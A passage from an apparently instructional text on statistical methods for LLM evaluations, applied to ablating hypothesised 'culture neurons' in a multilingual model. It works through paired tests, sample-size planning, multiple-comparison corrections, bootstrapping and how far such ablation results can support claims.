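or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Even this is slightly optimistic for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which here runs from 50.2% to 69.1%. The choice matters most near 0% and 100%. If a model gets every question right, the usual formula gives an interval with no width at all.

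The intact and ablated models answer the same questions, so an ablation study can compare them question by question, which is better than comparing two separate accuracies. Suppose ablation turns 10 of the 100 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 7.0 points, while using the change on each question gives 3.8 points.

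The exact test uses only the 15 answers that changed. If the ablation had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 10 heads in 15 tosses is 0.15, and counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles it to a $p$-value of about 0.30. This fall of 5 points on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence of damage. With 15 changes, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 for the $p$-value to fall below 0.05.

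Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the number of questions. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \text{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the change in score on one question. In the example, $D$ is 1 for 10% of questions, −1 for 5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. Detecting a fall of 5 points then takes about 463 questions. Miller's own example, with a variance of 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, takes 969.

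If the cells are independent and equally noisy, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single cell. Detecting a 5-point interaction therefore takes about 1,850 questions per cell, four times as many as detecting a 5-point effect in one cell. The language and culture effects are averages over cells, so their standard errors are about the same as a single cell's.

### Many cells, many chances

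Zhao and colleagues tested their 25 sets of culture neurons on all 25 cultures, which gives a matrix of 625 cells. Even if no ablation had any real effect, testing every cell at the 5% level would produce about 31 significant results by chance. Picking out striking pairs of cultures from the matrix is therefore risky, even when the pairs make geographical sense.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here requires a $p$-value below 0.00008. To reach that on the exact test, at least 15 answers would have to change from right to wrong, with none doing the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses only about eight correct answers on average, so a typical cell could not pass.

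Holm's method is less strict. It applies the same threshold to the smallest $p$-value, then divides the significance level by one fewer test at each step and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison the user ran, including those the user might otherwise leave out.

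Naming the comparisons in advance helps more than any correction. The Persian test has only three: the language effect, the culture effect and the interaction. For a 25-by-25 matrix, the experimenter could run a single test comparing the average on the diagonal with the average off it.

### Resampling questions and neurons

The questions are a sample from all the questions someone could have asked, and the random neurons are a sample from all the sets someone could have drawn. A bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty. With 500 templates, it works as follows:

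1. Draw 500 templates with replacement, keeping all four versions of each one together.
2. Pick one of the random neuron sets.
3. In each cell, subtract the accuracy after ablating the tested neurons from the accuracy after ablating the random ones. The intact model's accuracy cancels out.
4. Compute the language effect, the culture effect and the interaction.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each effect form its interval.

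The versions of a question have to stay together because a question that is hard for a model in one language is often hard for it in another. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem.

Yamamoto and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap samples to compare removing culture neurons with removing random neurons, against both the average of ten random sets and one set picked at random. They called a result significant only if it passed both comparisons. The model gemma-3-27b-it scored 69.8% on CulturalBench without its culture neurons and 78.3% on average without random ones, but the random sets varied so much that the difference was not significant under this rule.

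The number of random sets also limits what a test can show. If the tested neurons do more damage than all ten random sets, an ordinary random set would have had a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of doing the same. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 random sets, and more bootstrap samples can't make up for having fewer. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of having few questions either, since Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow in small samples as well.

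### The verdict on the 2,000 neurons

Suppose the test on 500 templates gives the damage listed above for the culture set. Suppose also that 24% of answers changed on Persian questions about Iran, 22% on German questions about Iran, and 8% in each of the other two cells. Treating the cells as independent and ignoring variation between random sets, the results are (illustrative):

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
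|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | −2.3 to 4.3 |
| Culture | 13 | 9.7 to 16.3 |
| Interaction | 2 | −4.6 to 8.6 |

The culture effect is clearly above zero. The other two intervals include zero, but that doesn't show that those effects are absent. To show that, the experimenter must decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests, called equivalence tests, to look for changes in models' behaviour. With a limit of 5 points in either direction, the language effect passes and the interaction doesn't. If the interaction estimate stayed at 2, bringing its interval within the limit would take about 2,450 templates.

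The experimenter can therefore say that the model relies on these neurons more for questions about Iran than about Germany, in both languages, and that any general effect on Persian is small. The neurons may still help somewhat more with Iran when the question is in Persian.

Calling them neurons for Iranian culture requires further checks. Country-name controls would show whether they only respond to the word "Iran". Questions about Iran's rivers and mountains would show whether they are involved in knowledge of the country in general. The experimenter should also run the whole test on neurons selected for Germany, to check whether questions about Iran are just easy to disrupt.

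This table gives the strongest claim that each pattern allows, assuming that the damage exceeds that from matched random neurons and that the pattern holds for more than one replacement value:

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Activations differ between the cells, with no ablation | The neurons respond to something that differs between the texts. |
| Damage to Persian texts about Iran but not German texts about Germany, with no other cells tested | The model needs the neurons for Persian, for Iranian content or for the combination. |
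| Damage in Persian on both countries, little in German | The model needs the neurons for Persian text, possibly because of its script or vocabulary. |
| Damage on Iran in both languages, little on Germany | The model needs the neurons for questions about Iran, whichever of the two languages they are in. |
| The same, after controls for names and for non-cultural facts | The model needs the neurons for the kind of Iranian cultural knowledge tested. |
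| Language and culture effects, with an interaction shown to be small | The set contributes to both, though different neurons in it may do each job. |
| Damage only on Persian questions about Iran, with all four cells translated | The model needs the neurons for Iranian content in Persian, and little for either alone. |
| Damage in both matched cells, little in the mismatched ones | The neurons matter when language and culture match, or for original wording if the mismatched cells are translations. |
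| Similar damage in all four cells | The model needs the neurons for these questions generally, with no evidence that they are specific to Persian or Iran. |
| No detectable damage, in a test able to detect a small effect | The model can do without the neurons on these questions, though they may still carry information about Persian or Iran. |
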